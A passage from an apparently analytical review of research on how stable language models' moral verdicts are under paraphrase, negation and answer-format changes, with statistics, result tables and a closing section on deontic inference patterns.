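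Human checks are stricter, but people disagree about what counts as a change. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers read 100 edited stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they overlapped on only one.

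The simplest measure of stability is the share of verdicts that stay the same, but it flatters a model that gives one answer most of the time. Agreement statistics correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a model answers "wrong" to 80% of cases in each of two wordings. If its answers to the two wordings were unrelated, they would still match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If they actually match 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply much the same idea to several sets of answers.

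Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get different verdicts when asked again. Flips under paraphrase therefore show an effect of wording only if they are more common than flips from repeating the identical question, a rate researchers call the noise floor. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each question three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time for 96.1% of the dilemmas and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%, so their noise floors were 3.9% and 13.4%.

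They also asked 200 of the questions 15 times each and measured how spread out the answers were, using normalised entropy:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Each p is the share of answers that gave a particular one of the five possible verdicts. NE is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they divide evenly among the five. If 12 answers give one verdict and 3 give another, NE is 0.31.

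### Early results

Scherrer and colleagues published MoralChoice, an early example of this work, in 2023. According to Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, it surveyed 28 models and included a measure of consistency in its statistics. Bonagiri and colleagues cite it as evidence of high inconsistency. The benchmark has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where there is a consensus about what to do, and 680 high-ambiguity ones. The division is useful because inconsistency may be justified on a close call but is hard to excuse in an easy case.

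SaGE, from 2024, looks at the principles behind a model's answers as well as the answers themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Take 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and write five paraphrases of each, which makes 50,000.
2. Have 11 models answer all of them in their own words. (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered only a tenth.)
3. Have another language model read each question and answer and state the "rule of thumb" behind it, such as "You should keep promises to friends".
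4. Turn the five rules for each question into vectors with a sentence encoder, and measure the cosine distance between every two.

The score is

SaGE = 1 − D × H / log n

where n is the number of rules, D is the average distance between them, and H is the entropy of the distances, using each rule's share of the total. D comes from an early version of the work, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues' *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024). The final paper prints average similarity in its place, probably by mistake, since five identical rules would then miss the top score.

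If five rules are all 0.4 apart, the score is 0.60. If four are identical and the fifth is at a distance of 1 from them, the average distance D is still 0.4, but the entropy H is lower and the score rises to 0.66. The entropy term therefore lowers the score slightly less for one odd answer than for general scatter, though the score depends mostly on the average distance.

The researchers also applied the score directly to the answers, and the highest result was 0.681. It is unclear which model got this score, because the final paper lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and the early version lists GPT-4. Older models scored much lower. The OPT models from 2022, for example, scored between 0.243 and 0.312, with the larger ones scoring higher.

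SaGE compares answers as vectors and does not count matching verdicts, so a score of 0.681 does not mean that a model is 68% consistent. Two answers can be close as vectors and still disagree, as earlier work on "not" in sentence embeddings showed. A perfect score is also not a realistic target, because the paraphrased questions, which were designed to mean the same thing, scored only 0.860 when compared with one another. The scores had a correlation of 0.56 with human judgments of whether answers were equivalent, or 0.59 when computed from the rules, so SaGE is at best a rough guide to whether a model changed its verdict.

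When the team repeated an identical question five times, the answers became less consistent as the temperature rose. Five paraphrases of the question produced less consistent answers even at low temperatures, where repetition did not change the answers, and raising the temperature made little difference.

They also found no correlation between consistency and accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the largest OPT model was right 71% of the time and the smallest 31%, yet both had very low consistency scores (0.146 and 0.164). Nine models are too few to rule out a weak relation, but accuracy did not guarantee consistency here.

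*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The main study covered 19 models and 107 languages, but the paraphrase check covered only two Llama 3 models and 14 languages. In that check, at least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer for 75.9% of the prompts.

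That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with two options, a model answering at random would give at least four matching answers out of five 37.5% of the time. Any two paraphrases got the same answer 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, which people usually call moderate agreement. Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement. Poor translation may explain some of it, because they used Google Translate to put the vignettes into languages such as Khmer and Uyghur.

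### Newer models and ten pairs

Newer models' verdicts seem much steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B in May 2026 on 100 scenarios, with reasoning off and then on (for Gemini, at a minimal and then a low setting). Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and in both modes each model gave the two wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs. With reasoning on, Claude and DeepSeek went from ten to nine, and the other three did not change.

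Ten pairs are too few to establish much. A model that kept its verdict on all ten could still have a true consistency rate as low as about 69%. A single flip may also be noise, since the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios varied when Madur asked the same question three times.

The ten pairs may also have been easy. The five models agreed well over all 100 scenarios (an alpha of 0.78 with reasoning off), but they were unanimous on 79 and agreed at close to chance on the other 21, with an alpha of 0.08. Some of that drop is automatic, because Madur picked out the 21 for containing disagreement. Still, a model's verdicts are most likely to change on contested cases, and a paraphrase test made of uncontested ones would miss this.

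### Everyday dilemmas, retold

The largest study of the question is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, from March 2026. It used 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, judged the edited versions. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers compared the resulting 129,156 judgments with each model's usual verdict on the original post.

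| Edit to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| change one trivial detail | 6.9% |
| remove one background sentence | 7.9% |
| add a trivial sentence, such as one about the weather | 8.1% |
| narrator says everyone supports them | 9.1% |
| narrator says they feel they messed up | 10.5% |
| narrator says the other person always behaves like this | 10.6% |
| narrator says they did nothing wrong | 11.0% |
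| narrator says most people think they overreacted | 11.6% |
| narrator admits having reacted like this before | 12.1% |
| remove the forum's slang and ask "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| retell the story in the third person | 27.3% |

The first three edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is largely noise. That is roughly right but slightly overstates the role of noise. Their noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which any of three runs differed, while they count a flip when one new verdict differs from the majority, which should happen less often by chance. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of the trivial edits, nearly twice its noise floor, so trivial edits probably have a small effect, at least on that model.

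The last two edits, which the researchers call point-of-view shifts, changed 24.3% of verdicts on average. They report that 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts under the trivial edits but flipped under these two. This figure seems to include any dilemma where at least one of the four models changed its answer, so it probably isn't the chance that a given verdict will change. Some flips were minor, such as from blaming the other person to blaming no one. About 55% of the flips under these two edits changed whether the narrator was to blame, or around 13% of all verdicts on the retold stories.

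The label "point of view" is also questionable. The edit that changed 21.3% of verdicts removed references to Reddit and replaced the forum's question with "Am I at fault?", and the researchers changed the instructions and answer options to match. The narrator stayed the same, since posts on the forum are already in the first person. Moving to the third person added only six percentage points.

The two questions differ slightly. A guest who carelessly breaks a vase is at fault, but hardly anybody would call them an asshole. A competent speaker could therefore answer the questions differently, and some of the 21.3% may reflect a correct understanding of the difference. To isolate the effect of perspective, a researcher would have to change only the narration and keep the question and answer options fixed.

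Changes that leave both the story and the question alone give cleaner evidence of how stable the verdicts are. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking the models to explain before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, changed 22.5% overall and 39% for GPT-4.1, though the location of the instructions has no bearing on who is to blame.

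Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such changes matter more than any edit to the story, but the comparison isn't like for like. They chose the 100 dilemmas so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. This gave the sample a larger share of verdicts that blame everyone or no one, which are the least stable. In the full collection, most verdicts blame the other party, and these rarely change.

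Verdicts flipped more often in dilemmas where the models were already undecided. When a model's repeated answers were nearly unanimous (a normalised entropy of 0.05), the predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At an entropy of 0.4, it was 35% to 55%. Much of the instability therefore comes from close calls, where a thoughtful person might also change their mind from one day to the next. None of these studies gave people the same paraphrases, so it is hard to say how much instability would be normal.

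### Which changes should matter

A changed verdict is a fault only if the edit gave no reason to change it. The weather on the day of a quarrel is almost never a reason, but some supposedly trivial edits are less clear. In one case, Gemini removed a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. At least three of the four models changed their verdicts, and it is not obvious that they were wrong to.

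Some of the other edits add evidence. A narrator's admission of having reacted like this before bears on whether the latest outburst was an understandable lapse. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence. A model whose verdicts never changed in response to such edits would be ignoring relevant facts. On this view, the surprising result in the table is that the admission changed verdicts only slightly more often than a remark about the weather did. That comparison needs some care, because many posts already had a clear verdict that the admission could only reinforce.

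It is harder to judge whether a verdict should change when the narrator sounds more confident. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. His confidence does not alter what he did, so it should not affect whether he was wrong to try to dissuade her. It may be evidence about his character, though, which is part of what the forum asks about. Across all the dilemmas, this kind of self-defence increased the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

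The two third-person retellings moved 1,852 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 away from it. Telling a story in the third person can be relevant to the verdict, because the reader no longer depends on one party's word. But a reader who distrusts self-serving accounts would have reason to be harsher on the first-person version. A habit of siding with the person who asks would explain the models' tendency better, although the new question and answer options may have contributed. The retellings also lost details. In one example, the narrator's "ex" became their "partner".

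Designers of a paraphrase test have to decide, before seeing the results, whether each edit would give a competent judge grounds to revise the verdict. An August 2026 study by Nokhiz and colleagues shows what can happen when they don't. The researchers put four scenarios to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with three prompts for each combination of scenario and ethical theory. They translated the answers into formal logic with help from Gemini and human annotators, then looked for conflicts between pairs of answers.

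One paper's headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%, but this comes from 7 of 9 pairs in a single cell, covering one scenario under one theory. Over all 108 pairs in the paper's tables, 19 conflicted, about 18%. More importantly, the prompts were not paraphrases. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband. One prompt gives the argument that lying to her breaks the duty to tell the truth, and another gives the argument that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Both end "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to the lie in the first and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent judge could well give opposite answers.

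Some of the conflicts the study counted may not be contradictions. In the researchers' worked example, one answer based moral correctness on motives and consequences, and the other based it on weighing honesty against harm. They counted this as an inconsistency because the two descriptions don't mean the same thing, but both could be true. Using the logic of obligation to check free-form answers against one another is promising, but this study is weak evidence about how inconsistent the models are.

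### Why a stable judge can still be a bad one

Competence with a word like "wrong" requires giving stable verdicts when a case is reworded without changing its meaning. Verdicts on close calls may vary somewhat, but an easy case should get the same verdict in any wording.

Stable verdicts under paraphrase are far from sufficient evidence that a model represents moral concepts. A judge that always answers "wrong" keeps 100% of its verdicts under every edit in the table, which beats all the models in this section. Chance-corrected statistics partly detect this problem, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, which makes kappa zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. But kappa would not detect a judge that condemned every story about lying and excused the rest, provided that it recognised lying in any wording. Detecting that judge requires cases where a lie is justified,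 and more generally edits that change the meaning and should change the verdict.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) reports an experiment in which the stability of a model's judgments and their quality diverged during training. The experiment used Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, and 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then judged them in pairs. Training rewarded the winning arguments, in the hope that a model that argued better would also judge better.

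| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| verdicts that change when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| advice that hedges or stays indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row uses MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios. Swapping the options preserves the meaning, so it tests the same kind of stability as paraphrasing. The model became more than twice as stable by this measure and far more direct. It was no less inclined to side with the speaker, slightly more willing to accept the user's premises, and slightly worse at the only task with a clear right answer.

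The changes for the worse are small, and the result comes from one small model with a single training run for each version. But the pattern recurred in two variants of the training, and acceptance of the user's framing had also risen when a larger Gemma model rescored the answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to reach a firm verdict will use the easiest available premise, which is the one the user supplied, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

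The third row of the table describes a failure that paraphrase tests cannot detect. A model that always sides with the narrator will excuse Maya when she tells the story and blame her when her flatmate does, but rewording either account will not change the verdict on it.

The extra stability did not require training. With four worked examples in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options swapped places, the best result in the study. The same examples reduced the model's tendency to side with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0%.

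## Whether moral verdicts follow negation and small changes of meaning

Researchers use paraphrases to test whether a model's verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. They use minimal pairs, such as the two versions of Maya's story that differ only in whether she has her flatmate's permission, to test whether the verdict changes when a small difference in meaning should change it. They have built such pairs by changing a few words in published scenarios. To test negation, they have used polarity pairs, which state the same proposal once with "should" and once with "should not".

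### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 scenarios from five psychology papers, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers checked that the model had not memorised the scenarios, and they called the result an anecdote. They also suggested that the task might be easy for a language model, because moral judgments often depend on obvious features such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. A model could pick up many of those features from vocabulary.

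Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models' moral ratings depend on a scenario's wording rather than its meaning. They rewrote 30 of the 464 scenarios so that each looked similar but meant something different. In one, changing a single letter meant that a man who had cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They recruited 400 Americans and kept 374, each of whom rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, with the aim of predicting human behaviour.

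| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between its own two sets of ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| people | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |

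The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios are weak evidence that models can tell a mild wrong from a terrible one. People's average rating was −1.96 or lower for 14 of the scenarios and 2.40 or higher for the other 16, so a judge that gave every bad act one low rating and every good act one high rating would reach a correlation of 0.99. The same problem appears in a preregistered study cited by *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026). In that study, a model's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, although the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

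On the reworded scenarios, a judge that ignored the edits and repeated people's ratings of the originals would score 0.54. Llama and Centaur scored slightly higher than that, but neither GPT model did. The edits moved people's average rating across zero for eight of the 30 scenarios, but never did so for GPT-4o-mini's.

| Original and edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
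| campaigning to release prisoners wrongfully / rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| paying off debts before buying things for oneself / food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| taking a shortcut on / running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Schröder and colleagues told both the people and the models that surprising words were not errors, since a reader could otherwise take "shave" for a typing error and rate what the writer presumably meant. The instruction may not have worked on the models, but typing errors can't explain the other rows, because "rightfully convicted" is ordinary English, and so is the wording about putting debts before children's food.

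Some of the 30 edits produced nonsense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People usually rated these near zero, and they disagreed about many reworded items. Their ratings of the shaved elder had a standard deviation of 2.26, so many of them still thought he had been wronged. Part of the average change of 2.20 in human ratings therefore reflects confusion, and a model whose ratings changed less was not always wrong. Results on the sensible edits are better evidence than the averages.

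The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. It is also unclear how far the failure extends beyond these items, since Liga and colleagues found that even small models from 2024 could usually tell which of two near-identical seatbelt stories was the moral one. I would guess that current models do much better on the prisoner and debt items.

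### "They should" and "they should not"

Negation allows a stricter test, because logic partly determines how answers to a proposal and its negation should relate. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal about each. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob. The proposal took four forms, and each model answered each form 30 times.

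Elkins and Chun count an answer as endorsing the act if the model agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". Their Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is then

NSI = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

across the forms of the proposal. It is 0 for a model whose endorsement never moves and 1 for a model that goes from never endorsing an act to always endorsing it. The table gives the endorsement rates for three groups of models over all 14 dilemmas, with the robbery as the example.

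| Proposal | Four small open-weight models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| he should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| he should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| he should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| he should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

For the small models (1 to 4 billion parameters), the swing is 0.77 − 0.24 = 0.53 on the simple pair and 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76 over all four forms. The longer proposals also bring in the daughter and a condition, so the larger swing is not an effect of negation alone, and Elkins and Chun don't claim that it is.

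The 77% is the rate at which the small models disagreed with "should not", not the rate at which they agreed with robbery. They agreed with "should not" 23% of the time and with "should" 24% of the time, so they rejected about three quarters of proposals under either wording.

A consistent judge with a firm view for or against every act would agree with exactly one proposal in each pair, so its two agreement rates would add up to 100%. The small models' rates add up to 47%, the US models' to 91% and the Chinese models' to 116%. The commercial models are therefore much closer to consistency on average, but not in every case. On the robbery, the US models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2% of the time, a total of 42%.

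That last result is strange, and it may come partly from the prompt, which never stated what the model should agree or disagree with. A model that opposed the robbery might answer "disagree", meaning that it disagreed with robbing the store. But if this happened often, the models' written reasons should have contradicted their answers, and human coders found such a conflict in only 4.5% of the US models' answers that they read.

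Models differed widely. Over all four forms, the NSI was 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.37 for GPT-5.2, and 0.18 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning seemed to make verdicts more stable, since the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20 and the version that doesn't scored 0.47. But this is only one pair of models, and even the reasoning version was not fully stable. Random sampling doesn't explain the instability, because setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it.

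### Rejecting both, and being counted as endorsing

"Should" and "should not" are contraries, so a coherent judge can reject both. In one of the 14 dilemmas, a parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a low-paid one that fits the parent's pacifist values. Someone who thinks the parent may take either job ought to disagree with both "should take the weapons job" and "should not take it". Elkins and Chun's scoring would record 0% endorsement under the first proposal and 100% under the second, and so give this sensible view the worst possible NSI.

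They acknowledge this and treat the index as an upper bound on instability. They also argue that the problem does not arise in practice. Two annotators read 198 of the answers, including the models' reasons, and only one answer was finally labeled "permissible but not required". This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the models were not rejecting both proposals on principle. The prompt offered only "agree" and "disagree" and asked for the decision before the reasons, so the models had little opportunity to say that either choice would be fine.

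The same human coding showed a larger problem with forced answers. Of the 198 answers, 102 counted as endorsing the act, but the annotators judged that only 63 of these supported it. Of the other 39 (38% of the 102), 25 opposed it, 8 were undecided, 5 were refusals or invalid, and 1 was the answer that called the act permissible.

Almost all of the error came from scoring disagreement with a prohibition as support for the act. None of the nine answers counted as endorsing a plain "should" was wrong, compared with 26 of 57 for the long negated proposal. The researchers deliberately included more negated proposals in the sample, so the 38% figure would be lower in a balanced one.

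The large swings mostly disappear when the annotators' labels replace the automatic count. Estimated support for the act across all the models was 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the long negated proposal. These estimates come from a small sample and pool very different models, but Elkins and Chun conclude that the small models' most extreme figures largely reflect opposition and refusals that the scoring mislabelled as endorsement.

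In 32% of the small models' coded answers, however, the reasons contradicted the decision, so a user who read only the word "disagree" would get the opposite advice from one who read only the explanation.

### A lean towards "no"

Turning down most proposals, whatever their content, looks like a habit of answering. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, had already found something similar in larger models. They compared models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people on realistic dilemmas, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In a second study, with 474 new participants, they reworded the questions so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so their advice reversed with the wording. In an invented example,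 a model answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

People were much more consistent. The models also had a separate bias, a stronger preference for inaction than people showed. Both biases reappeared in a third study using everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole.

Chat training is the likely source of both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur did not. The comparison is fairly clean because all three share the same pretrained model, but it covers only one model family.

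Models can favour one answer even when the question isn't about morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause is valid, in several formats. Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Braun had expected them to lean towards agreeing, as people do in surveys.

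The models clearly answered inconsistently, but Braun's published counts don't support describing this as "a bias towards no". A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this is valid?", giving 3,394 "no" answers over the 3,394 English questions. The actual totals were 2,505 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2,712 for Mistral Small, 2,442 for Gemma 2 27B, 2,374 for Llama 3.3 70B and 3,453 for GPT-4o. Four of the five models therefore said "yes" too often on this pair, and GPT-4o was close to balanced. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often each model chose the second option in a neutral format, but "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to the first option.

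### Taking an answer apart

Braun's data are hard to interpret because a "yes" or "no" combines a particular word, a usually fixed position in the list of options, and the affirmation or rejection of what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these independently in 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some with several reasoning settings.

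The basic measure compares how often a model chooses a given course of action when "yes" stands for it and when "no" does. The result is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for a model that always says "no" and 1 for a model that always says "yes". Huang computed it once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first:

bias with "yes" first = word effect + position effect

bias with "no" first = word effect − position effect

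Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 with "yes" first, close to saying "no" every time. This split into a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, which implies a bias of −0.49 with "no" first. So the model was drawn to the word "no" and also to whichever option came last. (Huang had fewer usable answers than planned for this model.)

GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had a bias of only −0.08 on the usual test, so an auditor who asked each question both ways would have passed it. But when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no" and every order was balanced, the model favoured affirming whatever position the question named, by 0.42. This cannot be a pull towards the word "yes", which was no longer an answer option, and it recurred with other pairs of labels.

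Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments therefore do not hold.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not remove them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Luna, more reasoning cut the pull towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22, but the result of the usual test hardly changed, so that test alone would have missed the improvement.

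Huang tested whether a steadier judgment lay behind the models' unsteady yes-no answers, using two methods that avoid those words. In the first, the models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance from −1 to 1. This stance varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, much less than the largest yes-no biases.

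In the other, the models stated their decision in their own words, and separate models recorded which course they had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. They disagreed only about whether an answer had committed to a course at all. The automatic judge that Elkins and Chun tried also made errors on this question, because it never recorded an answer as undecided or as a refusal. The stances recorded from free text correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. So these models usually had a fairly stable judgment, and the yes-or-no format distorted it.

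### Misreading, habit and unstable judgment

A model can fail a negation test for at least three reasons, which lead to different conclusions about whether it understands words such as "should".

| Cause | Answers to "should" and "should not" | If the model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| it misreads "not" or another small word | accepts both when it favours the act, rejects both when it opposes the act | the error remains |
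| it has a habit of agreeing or refusing | accepts both or rejects both, whatever the act | the error mostly disappears |
| its judgment is unstable | changes from one form or run to the next | the variation remains |

Only misreading the negation is direct evidence of surface relatedness, since the model is responding to "rob" and "store" and missing "not". Elkins and Chun favour this explanation for the small models, but their robbery figures don't fit it very well. Those models agreed with "he should rob the store" 52% of the time and never with "he should not rob the store", while a model that overlooked "not" would have agreed equally often with both. In the military dilemma, about firing on a building that probably shelters terrorists and civilians, the small models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both "should" and "should not". Elkins and Chun present this as ignoring the negation,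 but by their own formula it means that the models always agreed with "should fire" and always disagreed with "should not fire". Those answers are harsh but consistent with each other.

A habit of refusing fits the overall rates better, but it can't explain Schröder and colleagues' results, because their models gave ratings on a scale and could not default to "no". Centaur helps to separate the two causes. It showed no yes-no bias in Cheung and colleagues' study, yet it still largely missed the changes of meaning in Schröder and colleagues' scenarios. Averaging word vectors explains why some encoders lose "not", but there is no comparable explanation for why a chat model rated releasing the rightfully convicted as highly as releasing the wrongfully convicted.

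Real instability of judgment seems to matter mainly for close calls. Huang describes the chance that a model chooses a course of action as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's stance from the ratings, m is how far the form of the question shifts it, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to accepting. The sign depends on which way the question is put. Suppose that m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. A model with no preference (θ = 0) would choose the course 88% of the time under one form and 12% under the other. With a clear preference (θ = 0.8), it would choose the course more than 99% of the time under both.

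This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that paraphrasing flipped verdicts most often in dilemmas on which the models were already divided. It also means a set of easy cases can make a model look robust when it isn't. In Huang's data, Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias on average, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted values suggest that strong biases in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini had an equally small bias with reasoning off, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, so its consistency was genuine.

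## Reasoning with "must", "may" and "ought"

When a model gives a bad verdict on a dilemma, it may have misjudged the act or misunderstood a word such as "should", and telling these apart took a lot of work in the negation studies. It is simpler to test only whether the model knows what follows from a normative sentence. For example, "you must return the car" implies "you may return the car". Answering correctly requires no moral opinions, so this is the most direct test of inferential competence.

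### The patterns without "or"

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 one-step problems for *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, based on 11 patterns of inference. Each problem gives a premise and a hypothesis and asks whether the hypothesis follows. Eight patterns come from the deontic square of "must" and "may", and the other three involve "or". They tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the models' accuracy on the eight patterns without "or" when they answered directly. Guessing would score 50%.

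| Inference | Valid? | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory, so permitted | yes | 38% | 57% | 38% | 82% | 68% |
| not permitted, so not obligatory | yes | 82% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| not permitted, so obligatory not to | yes | 77% | 72% | 93% | 85% | 67% |
| not obligatory, so permitted not to | yes | 100% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
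| permitted not to, so not obligatory | yes | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| permitted, so obligatory | no | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| not obligatory, so not permitted | no | 100% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| permitted not to, so obligatory not to | no | 100% | 100% | 47% | 70% | 67% |

Four of the five models never inferred "obligatory" from "permitted", but they inferred "permitted" from "obligatory" between 38% and 82% of the time. A model that only associated "must" with "may" would treat both directions the same, so these four do represent the direction of the inference. Their typical mistake is to reject a valid inference. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, is much less reliable and often accepts invalid ones.

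### "Obligatory, so permitted"

The first two rows of the table should match because "obligatory, so permitted" and "not permitted, so not obligatory" are logically equivalent. If everything obligatory is permitted, then answering a question cannot be obligatory when it is not permitted. The same argument works in reverse. GPT-4o accepted "not permitted, so not obligatory" every time but "obligatory, so permitted" only 57% of the time.

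Ozeki and colleagues trace much of this inconsistency to the wording of the permissions. In one problem, the task is to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because a duty leaves no choice. That is a sensible reading of "can choose to", so the fault seems to lie with the problem. Even after seeing a worked example of the pattern, all five models also answered that having to follow the rules of a game does not imply that you can choose to follow them.

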